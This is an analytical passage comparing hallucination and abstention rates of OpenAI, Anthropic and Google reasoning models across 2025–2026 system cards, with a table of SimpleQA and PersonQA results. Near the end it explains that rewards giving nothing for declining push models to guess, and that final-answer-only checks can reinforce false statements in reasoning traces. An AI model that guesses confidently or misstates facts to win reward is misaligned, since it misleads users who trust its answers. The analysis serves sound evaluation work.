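The best-known report of reasoning models hallucinating more came from their developer, OpenAI (2025). In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which were trained by reinforcement learning to reason. It compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI appeared to have published no further details of PersonQA.

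Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave SimpleQA results for newer models without web access. The last column in the table is based on the assumption that the published rates are shares of all questions.

| Source and test | Model | Correct | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| April 2025, PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| April 2025, PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
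| April 2025, SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| April 2025, SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| April 2025, SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| August 2025, SimpleQA | GPT-4o (ordinary) | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| August 2025, SimpleQA | o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| August 2025, SimpleQA | gpt-5-main (ordinary) | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| August 2025, SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| August 2025, SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
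| August 2025, SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many false answers as o1 but also more correct ones. OpenAI says this is because o3 makes more claims overall, but adds that the cause needs more research. The figures are consistent with o3 declining to answer less often. It answered 12 percentage points more of the questions correctly than o1 and 17 points more falsely, so it attempted 29 points more in total.

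This does not show that reasoning increases hallucination, because o1, o3 and o4-mini all reason. The August figures include non-reasoning models, and the larger reasoning models did better than those on both measures. For example, gpt-5-thinking's rate of correct answers was 9 percentage points higher than gpt-5-main's, and its rate of false answers was 7 points lower. These are separate models, so the difference again combines the effect of reasoning with the effects of anything else that changed between them.

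Of the two small reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking-mini declines to answer far more often than o4-mini. Its rate of false answers is 49 percentage points lower, while its rate of correct answers is only 2 points lower. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would therefore put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gives far more false answers.

A reasoning model can recall more facts and still state more falsehoods. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues reported how often their models declined to answer. Part of the reasoning models' lead in the Zhang study could therefore come from guessing more, and the lower scores in the Yao study could include refusals as well as false answers, although its title refers to "hallucination". A training reward that gives nothing for declining encourages guesses, and one that checks only the final answer can reinforce false statements in the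 reasoning trace.

### System cards in 2026

More recent figures follow the same pattern. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower because the additional incorrect answers outweighed the additional correct ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors on conversations where users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings. This suggests that the gain does not require long reasoning. However, choosing conversations where earlier models had failed could favour a new model, especially if some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

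Accuracy on short closed-book questions has also risen between generations of reasoning models. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The later model may have stored more facts in pre-training, so the increase cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning or better reasoning.
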